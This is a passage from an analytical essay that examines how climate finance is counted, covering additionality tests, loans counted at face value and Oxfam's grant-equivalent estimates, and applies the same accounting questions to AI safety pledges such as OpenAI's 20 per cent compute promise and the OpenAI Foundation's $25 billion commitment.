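| Newly committed or paid out in the year | 14 | $9.2 billion (100%) |
| Above the level of development finance in 2009 | 6 | $8.9 billion (96%) |
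| Above 0.7% of national income | 3 | $1.9 billion (21%) |
| From a separate fund | 1 (Portugal) | Not known |

The increase in German development finance since 2009 was large enough to cover nearly all of the country's climate finance. But German aid was only 0.75 per cent of national income, so only the amount above 0.7 per cent passes the stricter-looking test. A year earlier, German aid was below 0.7 per cent, so none of that year's $8.2 billion in climate finance would have passed.

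Hattle's data do not show which budget the money came from, so we do not know whether it passes the test of coming from a separate fund. Passing would be weak evidence that the money is new anyway, because a government can pass by moving an old aid programme into a new fund with "climate" in its name.

The two tests that compare totals ignore what the extra money paid for. Aid reached a record in 2020, largely because of the pandemic. When a donor spends more on its Covid response, its total rises further above the threshold, and more of its climate finance counts as additional even if its climate budget has not changed.

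Hattle calls the 0.7 per cent test "strong" and the 2009 test "weak", but the strong test is not always harder to pass. Between 2011 and 2020, Denmark provided an average of $30 per inhabitant a year in climate finance that passed the strong test and only $8 that passed the weak one. The Netherlands also did better on the strong test. Both had been generous donors and then cut back. The 0.7 per cent test credits donors for a high level of aid even if it is falling, whereas the 2009 test credits them for increasing aid, however little they gave before. The 2009 test is therefore better suited to promises of new money, which are promises to increase funding.

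### How much could have been new

Mitchell and colleagues applied the 2009 test to the donors as a group. They added up all the development finance that developed countries provided, including aid, less generous loans, export credits and payments into multilateral institutions, without judging which projects were really about climate. The total rose by $29 billion, from $178 billion in 2009 to $207 billion in 2018. They then added the $14.6 billion in private finance that donors said they had mobilised in 2018, assuming that the 2009 figure was zero.

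By this test, at most $43.6 billion of climate finance could have been additional in 2018. The OECD reported $78.9 billion for that year, so at least $35.3 billion, or 45 per cent, was not new.

Some of the choices behind the limit favour the donors. Mitchell and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, and the increase includes $7.5 billion more for refugees in donor countries and $3.5 billion more for scholarships and student costs there. One choice works against the donors, because the limit includes only what they pay into development banks, while the OECD's $78.9 billion includes what the banks lend. So part of the gap may be money the banks borrowed on capital markets rather than money donors took from other aid.

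Countries within the group also differed widely. Germany increased its development finance by $17.4 billion, while the United States, Canada and Spain provided less than in 2009. Japan reported more than $9 billion of climate finance from its bilateral aid in 2018, yet that aid had barely grown since 2009. France reported $4 billion, but its aid had grown by just under $1 billion.

Hattle ran the strong and weak tests country by country on all the public climate finance that 23 donors reported for 2011–2020. Of the $295 billion total, $20 billion (7 per cent) passed the strong test and $141 billion (48 per cent) passed the weak one. (UNCTAD gives the weak result as 52 per cent, but that is the share that failed.) The share passing the weak test fell from 60 per cent in 2011 to 46 per cent in 2019, then rose to 65 per cent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Only Luxembourg, Norway and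 Sweden kept their aid above 0.7 per cent of national income throughout the period.

An earlier paper, CARE's *How much climate finance is ‘new and additional’?*, found that 46 per cent of climate finance in 2018 was additional to 2009 aid levels. Mitchell and colleagues' limit for the same year is 55 per cent. The two calculations cover different kinds of money, but both suggest that around half of the reported total was not new.

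UNCTAD examined the rest of the aid budget. If climate finance had come on top of ordinary aid, the latter should have kept pace with donors' economies. Instead, aid without a climate objective fell from 0.31 per cent of donors' national income in 2009 to 0.25 per cent in 2023, excluding support for Ukraine and the cost of hosting refugees. This aid still rose in dollars, but the fall in its share is worth roughly $35 billion a year at 2023 incomes.

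That fall could mean that donors diverted money from schools and clinics to solar farms, or that they relabeled some of the schools and clinics as climate projects, in which case non-climate aid shrank only on paper. We can't tell from the figures which happened, but the climate money wouldn't be new in either case.

UNCTAD's widest measure covers all development finance from developed countries, including their share of what the banks lend. It grew by $160 billion between 2009 and 2023, or by $86 billion after inflation. Without refugee costs and money for Ukraine, the real increase was about $13 billion. Leaving out refugee costs is easy to defend, because donors spend that money at home. Leaving out Ukraine is more debatable, since that money did go abroad, but little of it related to climate. Even the $86 billion is less than the roughly $104 billion in public climate finance that the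 OECD counted for 2023.

### Growth without donor effort

Development banks lend far more than donors pay into them. They borrow on capital markets against the capital their shareholders provide (leverage). They also relend what earlier borrowers repay, some of which donors contributed before climate change was a recognised concern. And they receive money from countries that have no climate finance obligations.

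According to UNCTAD, multilateral institutions paid out $2.40 for every dollar they received from the OECD's donor committee in 2009, and $3.10 in 2023. Suppose donors paid in $10 billion in both years. The institutions' spending would rise from $24 billion to $31 billion, and if the extra $7 billion went to climate projects, most of it would count towards the donors' goal. The attribution shares do not prevent this, because they only divide the credit between groups of shareholders. The donors' part grows with the bank's lending, whether or not they have paid in more.

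Mobilised private finance can have the same effect. In 2024 it rose by 33 per cent to $30.5 billion, while public climate finance fell by 2.6 per cent to $101.6 billion (BSS/AFP, 2026). The official total still rose. More than half of the private money came through development banks. *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, also attributes recent growth to development banks and private investors rather than bilateral public money.

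The extra finance is still real. A country that borrows to build a wind farm does get the wind farm, and the Copenhagen text includes a promise to "mobilise" money from private as well as public sources. The extra finance belongs in a total that measures what developing countries receive, but it's misleading for donors to present that total as a measure of their own effort. An AI company could cause the same confusion if it gave $1 million to a safety fund, persuaded other donors to add $9 million and reported $10 million as its contribution.

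### The spending that nobody can observe

A serious objection to all these calculations is that additionality compares what a donor spent with what it would have spent without the pledge, which nobody can observe. UNCTAD gives the example of a country that was already planning to cut its aid. If it provides climate finance and its other aid falls, it will appear to have diverted the money, although the other aid would have fallen anyway.

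The usual reply is that a fixed baseline still sets an upper limit. If a group of donors spends $44 billion more than it did in 2009, no more than $44 billion can be new, whatever the donors were planning. The figure from Mitchell and colleagues is based on this reasoning, which requires only published records.

The reply is sound as long as donors' spending would not have fallen below the baseline without the pledge. Take a donor that gave $10 billion in 2009 and gives $12 billion now. If it would have given $11 billion without the pledge, only $1 billion is additional, and the $2 billion increase works as an upper limit. But if it would have cut its spending to $8 billion, $4 billion is additional, and the $2 billion limit is too low.

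For most donors the first case seems more likely. Their economies grew after 2009, and many had promised in 2005 to raise their aid towards 0.7 per cent of national income. Spain, which cut its aid during the euro crisis, may be an exception. The limit is therefore better evidence about donors as a group than about any one of them. If a donor claims more than its increase, it is reasonable to ask it for the budget plans it abandoned.

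The amount of aid that counts as additional also depends on the choice of baseline. In one comparison, the Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, estimated additional aid between 2009 and 2021 at either about zero or about $40 billion a year, depending on the method. Donors had reported at least $46 billion in climate finance supported by aid.

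Gurresø and Jackson discuss a proposal to measure new money against projected future aid as well as present aid. A projection comes closer to what the donor would have spent without the pledge, which nobody can observe, and it would be fairer to a donor that really had planned cuts. But the donor knows its plans best and would probably write the projection itself. It could then count more of its later spending as new by setting the projection lower.

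## Loans counted at face value

Most public climate finance consists of loans. They came to $69 billion in 2024, about two-thirds of the public money, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*. Argus Media reported that grants made up 29 per cent. The official total counts each loan at face value, the full amount lent, so a dollar that must be repaid adds as much to it as a dollar given away.

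Some of these loans are concessional, meaning they have a low interest rate, a long repayment period or a grace period before repayment begins. About three-quarters of the bilateral loans in the OECD's latest figures were concessional. But a loan on ordinary commercial terms also counts in full, even if the lender expects to profit from it.

### What a loan gives away

The grant equivalent of a loan is its face value minus the present value of the repayments:

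Grant equivalent = F − [R₁/(1 + d) + R₂/(1 + d)² + … + Rₙ/(1 + d)ⁿ]

F is the face value, R₁ is what the borrower pays in the first year, including interest, n is the number of years, and d is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which money loses value by arriving later. The grant element is the result divided by F.

Take a $100 million loan at 2 per cent interest, which the borrower repays in one sum after ten years. The borrower pays $2 million in interest every year and returns the $100 million at the end. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the ten interest payments are worth $15.4 million today and the final repayment $61.4 million. Together they are worth $76.8 million, so the lender has in effect given away the other $23.2 million. Other discount rates give very different answers for the same loan:

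| Discount rate | Present value of repayments | Grant equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $104.6 million | −$4.6 million |
| 3% | $91.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 5% | $76.8 million | $23.2 million |
| 9% | $55.1 million | $44.9 million |

If the whole loan is for climate purposes, it counts as $100 million of climate finance in every row, including the row where the lender makes money.

Counting loans at face value also favours them over grants. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the loan costs the donor $8.5 million. If the donor spent that amount on grants instead, it could report only $8.5 million, so it gets nearly 12 times as much credit for lending.

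### The dispute over the discount rate

A donor that borrows at 3 per cent to lend at 2 per cent loses one percentage point a year, so the natural rate for measuring its cost is 3 per cent plus something for the risk that the borrower defaults. It is equally correct to use 9 per cent to measure what the loan is worth to a poor country that would otherwise have to borrow at that rate, since the country saves seven points a year.

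Governments have already had this argument over ordinary aid. Under the old rules, a loan counted as aid if it had a grant element of at least 25 per cent at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Donors counted the full amount when they paid it out and subtracted repayments as they came in, as the UK government's *Grant Equivalent Technical Note* explains. When interest rates fell, 10 per cent became far too high. Donors could borrow cheaply enough to lend at a profit and still call the loan aid, according to *On measuring loan concessionality in Official Development Assistance*.

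In 2014 the OECD's donor committee agreed to count only a loan's grant equivalent as aid, a change that took effect in 2018. Development Initiatives' *Modernising ODA loans* gives the new discount rates as 6 per cent for loans to upper-middle-income countries, 7 per cent for lower-middle-income countries and 9 per cent for the poorest. At these rates, the loan in the example would count as $29.4 million of aid to an upper-middle-income country or $35.1 million to a lower-middle-income one. For one of the poorest countries, the loan's grant element would be 44.9 per cent, just short of the 45 per cent minimum for that group, so it would not count as aid.

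The best-known critic of these rates is Steve Cutts, a former OECD official who later helped to write Oxfam's estimate of climate finance. In *Giving Credit Where Credit's Due*, Cutts (2022) points out that the committee built them on a flat 5 per cent taken from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF had chosen that figure for reasons that had little to do with what a loan costs Japan or Germany. For example, lower rates had raised the measured debt of poor countries and so reduced how much they could borrow under IMF rules. When Cutts was writing, the OECD's own reference rates for government lending were about 2 per cent in yen and 1.5 per cent in euros.

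Cutts worked through several examples. If Japan lends to Indonesia for 30 years at 1 per cent, with ten years' grace, the committee's method counts 62 per cent of the loan as aid. At the lower reference rate, the cost to Japan is 18 per cent of the loan, or 30 per cent with an allowance for default. If France lends to Algeria for 15 years at 4 per cent, the method counts 12 per cent as aid, although France would expect a profit even after allowing for default.

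The lower rates come from the OECD's export credit rules, which governments use to judge the generosity of "tied" aid, meaning aid that the recipient must spend with the donor's own companies. Publish What You Fund's *Giving Credit Where Credit's Due Q&A* suggests why nearly the same governments keep two sets of rates. A high discount rate in export credits would let rivals win contracts with loans that look generous but cost them little, whereas in aid statistics it makes every donor look better. This is an argument about motive, but the export credit rules show that donors already accept a more realistic rate for another purpose.

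The OECD replies in *Modernising official development assistance (ODA) frequently asked questions* (2025) that no discount rate is a universal benchmark and that the committee deliberately chose stability over precision. If the rate followed the market, a loan could count as aid one year, not the next, and again the year after, which would make aid budgets hard to plan. The OECD adds that the choice has little effect on total aid, since loans make up less than 10 per cent of it in grant equivalents. Stability is a good reason to use an average rate, but it doesn't explain why the average should be well above what donors pay to borrow. The argument that loans are a small part of aid also hardly applies to climate finance, where they are most of the public money.

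The committee adds one, two or four percentage points to the 5 per cent, depending on the borrower's income group, to cover possible losses from default. The French finance ministry defended this in *The new rules for Official Development Assistance loans* (Trésor-Economics, 2016) as a way to recognise the donor's exposure to risk and give more credit for lending to countries with little access to markets. But income is a poor guide to risk. Cutts notes that Iraq and Botswana were both upper-middle-income countries, so both got one extra point, although the OECD's export credit experts put Iraq in the highest risk category and Botswana in one of the lower ones.

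Donors can also count the risk of default twice. Devpolicy Blog's *A note on current problems with ODA as a statistical measure* (2019) explains that donors get credit for this risk when they make a loan and, if they later forgive the loan, can also report the amount forgiven. A cap keeps the total credit for a loan from exceeding its face value, but it doesn't prevent the double counting.

It is less clear whether these rules have pushed donors towards lending. Cutts cites a 38.7 per cent real rise in the grant equivalent of donors' loans to governments in 2020, while the OECD says that lending practices have not changed significantly. Since 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, the rise is weak evidence that the rules changed lending, and Cutts accepts that nobody can show that they caused the growth of climate loans.

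### Britain, France and Japan

Counting loans at face value favours donors that lend over those that give grants. In 2021 Joe Thwaites, then at the World Resources Institute, told the news site Energy Monitor that Britain provided about 90 per cent of its bilateral climate finance as grants and France less than 5 per cent. France's contribution appeared larger than Britain's at face value, but it would be far smaller in grant equivalents.

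To see the effect, suppose Britain reports $1 billion, 90 per cent of it in grants, France reports $2 billion, 5 per cent of it in grants, and Japan reports $2 billion, all in concessional loans. The amounts are invented, but the grant elements in this table are those Oxfam calculated for 2024 from actual climate loans, with the average for all donors used for Britain.

| Donor | Face value | Grant equivalent, Oxfam's discount rates | Grant equivalent, OECD aid rates |
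|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $1.00 billion | $0.93 billion | $0.95 billion |
| France | $2.00 billion | $0.73 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Japan | $2.00 billion | $0.84 billion | $1.39 billion |

Britain moves from last place to first at Oxfam's discount rates, and to second at the OECD's. Japan's place depends most on the discount rate, because it lends for long periods in a currency with very low interest rates. Oxfam calculates that Japan's concessional climate loans had a grant element of 42 per cent in 2024, compared with 70 per cent at the OECD's rates.

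Oxfam's estimates of what the three countries actually provided rank them differently in different years. For 2024 it credits Britain with $1.9–2.9 billion, France with $1.5–2.3 billion and Japan with $1.3–1.8 billion. For 2023 it credits Japan with $4.7–5.8 billion, about three times as much as either of the others. These figures exclude each country's payments to multilateral institutions. Oxfam warns against using them to compare countries, because its upper estimates give less credit to donors that count their own projects strictly.

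### Oxfam's estimate for 2024

Oxfam calls its measure "climate-specific net assistance" and intends it to show the financial effort that developed countries make for climate action. In *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) start from the OECD's project database because donors' reports to the UNFCCC lack the information they need. They remove providers that are not developed countries and apply the OECD's attribution shares to the development banks' lending.

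Oxfam then counts only the climate-related part of each bilateral project. The low estimate uses the strictest percentages that any donor applies to its Rio markers, 30 per cent for "significant" projects and 85 per cent for "principal" ones. The high estimate uses 50 and 100 per cent, or the donor's own percentage if that is lower. (A project tagged "significant" for both adaptation and emission cuts can count for up to 100 per cent.) Oxfam accepts the development banks' own climate percentages without reduction.

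Finally, they convert what remains into grant equivalents. Grants count in full. For bilateral loans, the discount rate is the donor government's long-term borrowing rate plus up to three percentage points for default risk. Where the data allow, they calculate each donor's average grant element from the terms of its actual loans, and they use the overall average for the other donors. For development banks, they mostly rely on the banks' published lending terms, with low and high estimates where the terms are given as a range. Export credits, guarantees, equity investments and mobilised private finance count as zero.

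Suppose Japan makes a $100 million concessional loan and tags it as "significant" for adaptation only. Japan counts half the value of such projects, so it would report $50 million. Oxfam would treat 30 to 50 per cent of the loan as climate-related and 42 per cent of that as given away, which leaves $13–21 million. Now suppose the World Bank's main lending arm makes a $100 million loan with a climate share of 40 per cent. The official total would include the $28.5 million attributed to developed countries. Oxfam puts this lender's average grant element in 2024 at −4.6 per cent, so its estimate of the effort would be slightly below zero.

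Kowalzig and colleagues estimate developed countries' effort in 2024 at $32.5–44.5 billion, compared with $136.7 billion reported. Before rounding, the figures divide as follows:

| Channel | Reported, 2024 | Oxfam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral finance | $43.9 billion | $18.9–28.0 billion |
| Development banks | $50.5 billion | $9.9–11.3 billion |
| Climate funds and other multilateral bodies | $7.2 billion | $4.0–5.4 billion |
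| Export credits | $4.6 billion | 0 |
| Mobilised private finance | $30.5 billion | 0 |
| Total | $136.7 billion | $32.7–44.7 billion |

Development banks provide more money than bilateral agencies at face value but much less in grant equivalents. Oxfam puts the grant equivalent of the banks' finance at 22 per cent at most of what they reported, compared with 64 per cent for bilateral finance. The banks' share is lower because they give fewer grants and charge interest closer to market rates.

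Loans explain only part of the $92–104 billion gap between the two totals. More than a third of the gap comes from counting private finance and export credits as zero. Zero is reasonable for private investment if the aim is to measure what governments give up, but it is harder to defend for guarantees, because a government has to pay when a guaranteed borrower defaults. Thwaites told Energy Monitor that there is no agreed method for calculating the grant equivalent of guarantees or equity.

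The grant-equivalent total is far below the reported one with either Oxfam's discount rates or the disputed ones the OECD uses for aid. With the OECD's rates, Oxfam's total for 2024 would be $36.6–49.3 billion, only $4–5 billion higher than with its own. The difference was about $10 billion in 2023 and has shrunk because governments now pay more to borrow.

Loan terms vary widely, and some of the averages behind the estimates rest on little data. Portugal's average grant element for concessional loans was 7.5 per cent in 2023 and 43.2 per cent in 2024, which suggests that a few loans can decide the figure for a small donor. Oxfam no longer counts all non-concessional loans as zero, so the rise from its estimate of $28–35 billion for 2022 is not a reliable measure of growth. Oxfam nevertheless compares an overstatement of $88 billion in 2022 with about $100 billion in 2024 in its press statement.

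That statement says rich countries "inflated" their climate finance. Kowalzig and colleagues are more careful. They write that their results do not make the reported figures "erroneous", or inconsistent with the way developed countries agreed to measure progress. They object that figures compiled this way do not show what donors give up.

### The case for counting the whole loan

The defenders' best argument is the wording of the goal. Developed countries promised to "mobilise" $100 billion, not to give it away. The UNFCCC's *Climate Finance Decision Booklet* (2022) reprints a decision from the 2021 Glasgow climate conference in which all governments, including those of developing countries, expressed concern that donors had missed the goal. One reason they gave for the shortfall was "challenges in mobilizing finance from private sources". Private investment has no grant equivalent, so if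 it was supposed to help meet the goal, the goal cannot have been $100 billion in grant equivalents.

The borrower can also use the whole loan. A $100 million loan can pay for a $100 million solar park, even though it costs the donor only $8.5 million. Many poor countries cannot borrow for decades at 2 per cent from anyone else, and some can hardly borrow at all. Thwaites adds that a finance ministry may need to set aside only part of a loan in its budget, so it can offer more money as loans than as grants. Even Cutts accepts that loans help scarce aid go further, and that donors can lend the repayments again.

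These arguments work best for projects that earn or save money. A wind farm in a country that imports diesel saves fuel, and the savings can repay the loan. A sea wall brings in no revenue, so the government has to repay the loan from taxes, even though other countries mostly caused the damage. Donors partly follow this distinction. In Oxfam's estimates for 2024, donors' effort was at most 52 per cent of reported finance for adaptation and 19 per cent for emission cuts, though some of that difference arises because Oxfam counts private finance as zero.

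None of this justifies counting a loan on market terms the same way as a grant. If a country could have borrowed the same sum on the same terms elsewhere, the loan doesn't let it build anything more. If cheap, long-term loans are scarce, that is a reason to give lenders credit for making them, but counting loans at face value gives the same credit for every loan of the same size.

### Effort and money received

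Much of the dispute comes from using one number for several purposes. The loan in the example costs the donor $8.5 million if the donor can borrow at 3 per cent. It is worth $44.9 million to a country that would otherwise pay 9 per cent, and it puts $100 million in the borrower's account. People need the $8.5 million figure to judge whether rich countries are making a sacrifice, and the $100 million figure to judge whether the solar park has its funding.

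Even money received can be counted before or after repayments. The borrower pays back $120 million over ten years, so by the end the loan has moved $20 million from the poorer country to the richer one. Eurodad criticises the OECD's climate report for overlooking this burden. The old aid statistics subtracted repayments of the sum lent but not interest, so every fully repaid loan eventually counted as zero, however generous its terms. This was unfair to donors that lent cheaply. Grant equivalents avoid that fault, but they do not show how much a country owes in a given year.

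The same distinction applies when an AI company sells compute to safety researchers at a discount. The researchers receive all of the compute, but the company gives up at most the discount.

Climate donors could publish both the effort a loan represents (its grant equivalent) and the money the recipient receives (its face value). They have already calculated grant equivalents for much of their lending, because they must report aid loans to the OECD in that form. The same Japanese loan of $100 million can therefore appear as about $70 million in the aid statistics and $100 million in the climate accounts.

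*Issues and Options* (2024), a paper from the US think tank Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), says the Paris Agreement's rules make reporting the grant equivalent optional for bilateral, multilateral and mobilised money. Kowalzig and colleagues say developed countries strongly resisted a requirement and do not use the option consistently. Governments are due to review the rules in 2028. The required information that C2ES lists includes the type of loan but not its interest rate or repayment period, so when a country omits the grant equivalent, an outsider cannot calculate it from the country's report.

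## What has been promised for AI safety so far

AI companies, foundations and governments have begun to promise specific amounts of support for AI safety. One company promised a share of its chips and later a billion dollars' worth of cheap access to its software. Its foundation promised cash, and a chipmaker promised computing time. No official body adds these promises up as the OECD does for climate finance. A total would be a poor measure of support for AI safety, because some of the money is for curing diseases and protecting waterworks.

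### Twenty per cent of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". A share of compute looks harder to inflate than a sum of money because a company can count its chips.

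*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation that draws on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reports that the team never came close to receiving that share. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and just after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

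Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. But Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and the sources disagreed only about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the OpenAI board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Another said it went back to the team's first days.

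One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. The source gave three possible readings. To compare them, suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Very little at first, most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

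The pledge in the top row is for four times as much compute as either of the others. The bottom two are for the same amount, but a team that expects to exist for only four years can do much less with compute that arrives in its fourth year.

The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, put the team's share of the company's compute at about 1–2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, Tech Brew reports. If that percentage refers to the compute of July 2023, the team got a tenth or less of what it was due under the first reading and less than half under the second. Under the third reading, OpenAI was on schedule. Although the promise named a percentage, a starting date and a period, it allowed the company to provide almost nothing for three years.

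The words "to date" also matter because they tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute grew tenfold over the four years, devoting the full 20 per cent of the 2023 amount every year would take only 2 per cent of what it had at the end. Many people nevertheless took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. One advantage of a fixed base is that the company cannot shrink it later. But to check the pledge, an outsider would have to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

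### How the purpose grew wider

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20 per cent of the compute it had then secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It added that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

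OpenAI was right that its 2023 announcement did not reserve the compute for the Superalignment team. In it, the company called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many other teams to contribute. Critics replied that people inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, which may be true.

The reply is much weaker on what the compute was for. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to act as people intend. "AI safety" also covers work that OpenAI needed for its current products, such as training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests or testing a model before its release. If that work counts, the company could meet much of the pledge with compute it was going to use anyway. Climate donors practise the same kind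 of relabeling, except that they change the description of their projects, while OpenAI changed the description of its pledge.

The letter also replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", which sets no deadline. The original four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI has broken the promise, even on the narrow reading of its purpose. Still, the refusals of compute requests in 2023 and 2024 are good evidence that the pledge had little effect on the company's decisions. A manager who had to find a fifth of the July 2023 compute for this work within four years would probably not have turned down requests from the main team doing it.

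Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. This interview remark did not revise the pledge, but "safety-adjacent" would be an even looser accounting category than the "significant" tag that climate donors put on their projects.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the job of checking the 20 per cent. The shortfall became public because employees and former employees talked to a reporter, and they took a risk in doing so. Kahn explains that people who left the company had to sign an agreement under which it could claw back their shares if they criticised it. (Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and was changing the paperwork.)

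Outside reviewers can at least compare companies' public promises from one year to the next. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, had seven reviewers grade nine AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Like spending pledges, these promises were voluntary, and the companies could rewrite them. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. From this evidence they could notice changes in wording, but they could not have measured how many chips a research team received.

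### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The largest sum linked to AI safety comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and "AI resilience". It did not divide the money between them or set a deadline. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says only that the foundation will spend the money "in the years ahead". The foundation could therefore give $24 billion to medical research and $1 billion to AI resilience and still meet its commitment.

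AI resilience also covers much more than AI safety research. In March 2026 the foundation's chair listed three initial areas for it: the effect of AI on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models (Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The list also included cybersecurity by June, when Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, published his essay.

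Only the model safety part closely matches what most people would call AI safety research. It covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research on keeping models truthful and under human control. The biosecurity part can pay for protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, and Taylor includes natural outbreaks. Anyone counting the money for AI safety research would have to leave this work out, even though it may well save more lives per dollar than another study of language models.

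The foundation has been open about this choice. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought the outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now considers this one part of a larger problem. In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), Zaremba says "There is no way to align fire" and argues that society has to withstand a technology's effects as well as improve the technology. Others have been less careful with the terms. The headline of *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) lists health, jobs and "AI safety" as the purposes of the foundation's spending, although the programme has a different name and a wider scope.

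### What the foundation has granted

Taylor said in March that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes this as an early tranche of the $25 billion commitment, but Taylor said only that it "includes early investments" towards that commitment. The $1 billion also covers community programmes, which are not mentioned in the larger commitment, so subtracting all of it from the $25 billion would overstate the foundation's progress.

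These are the main grants and programmes it announced between April and October 2026:

| Month | Purpose | Amount | Counts towards the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Alzheimer's research | $100 million | Yes |
| May | Jobs and "economic futures" | $250 million | Unclear |
| June | AI resilience | More than $130 million | Yes |
| September | Public health and biology datasets | More than $125 million | Yes |
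| October | Community organisations | $50 million | No |

It is unclear whether the foundation's jobs money counts as AI resilience funding. Zaremba writes in a footnote to the essay that the economic effects of AI belong to the broader resilience agenda, but that the foundation runs this work as a separate programme. By June, the foundation had announced about $380 million for AI resilience with the jobs money included and about $130 million without it, and both totals are defensible.

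In June the foundation was still "working to finalize" even the $130 million in grants, for organisations it said it would name soon. In late September the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to the June essay as the latest news from the programme. By contrast, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names recipients of the September data grants and describes their projects. As an illustration only, if the foundation divided the $130 million equally among the four areas of AI resilience, model safety would get about $33 million, or 0.13 per cent of the headline $25 billion.

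The foundation's total spending has grown quickly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and had paid out several hundred million by early December. If so, it has already met its March target, at least counting approvals. A gap between approval and payment is normal for multi-year grants, as long as the foundation counts each grant at only one of the two stages.

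The money also passes a simple test of additionality, because nearly all of the $1 billion is new when measured against the foundation's giving in either 2024 or 2025. Griffin puts its 2024 grants at $7.6 million. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

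But the foundation and the company keep separate budgets. If the foundation gave $100 million to university researchers who study model safety, and OpenAI cut its own safety research by the same amount, the foundation could truthfully report $100 million of new money even though total spending on safety research had not changed. An outsider would need figures from both to notice. The universities' work would still be independent of the company, and Zaremba gives this independence as a reason for funding it.

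Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI equity. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. At that valuation, the $25 billion it has promised is about 15 per cent of its assets. To pay these grants it has to turn some of the shares into cash, and the amount it can raise depends on the success of the company whose risks it is trying to reduce. Because the promise is a sum in dollars, a fall in the share price would not reduce what the foundation owes, but it could delay payment.

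The tax filing lets outsiders do some checking, because it shows what the foundation owned and how much it gave away, under rules the foundation did not write. But the filing is slow to appear. The 2025 figures became public in December 2026, so on the same timetable the 2026 grants would appear near the end of 2027.

### A small pledge that the foundation kept

The foundation's clearest promise is to fund community organisations, not safety research. In September 2025 it launched the $50 million People-First AI Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that it awarded $40.5 million to 208 organisations that December and the remaining $9.5 million later. It then promised another $50 million for 2026 and awarded it to 163 nonprofits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

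The promise was easy to keep and easy to check. It was a fixed sum in cash for a defined group of recipients, and the foundation published who received the 2026 money. The tax filing supports its account of the first round, since about $41 million to more than 200 organisations is almost exactly what the foundation said it had awarded by the end of 2025. (The match also suggests that the foundation gave hardly anything for other purposes that year, including AI safety.)

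The comparison with safety research is a little unfair. Anyone can confirm that a community theatre in Ohio is a nonprofit, but judging whether a project on training language models reduces harm may take an expert. The fund also gives its money without restrictions, so the foundation need not show what each dollar paid for. But several features would carry over to a safety pledge even without an agreed definition of safety: a total, a year, cash, outside recipients and a published list.

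### OpenAI's billion dollars of security tools

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, not the foundation, committed $1 billion to help organisations that run essential services defend against cyberattacks. Recipients include water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, at first in the United States. They will get subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, along with training and technical support, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

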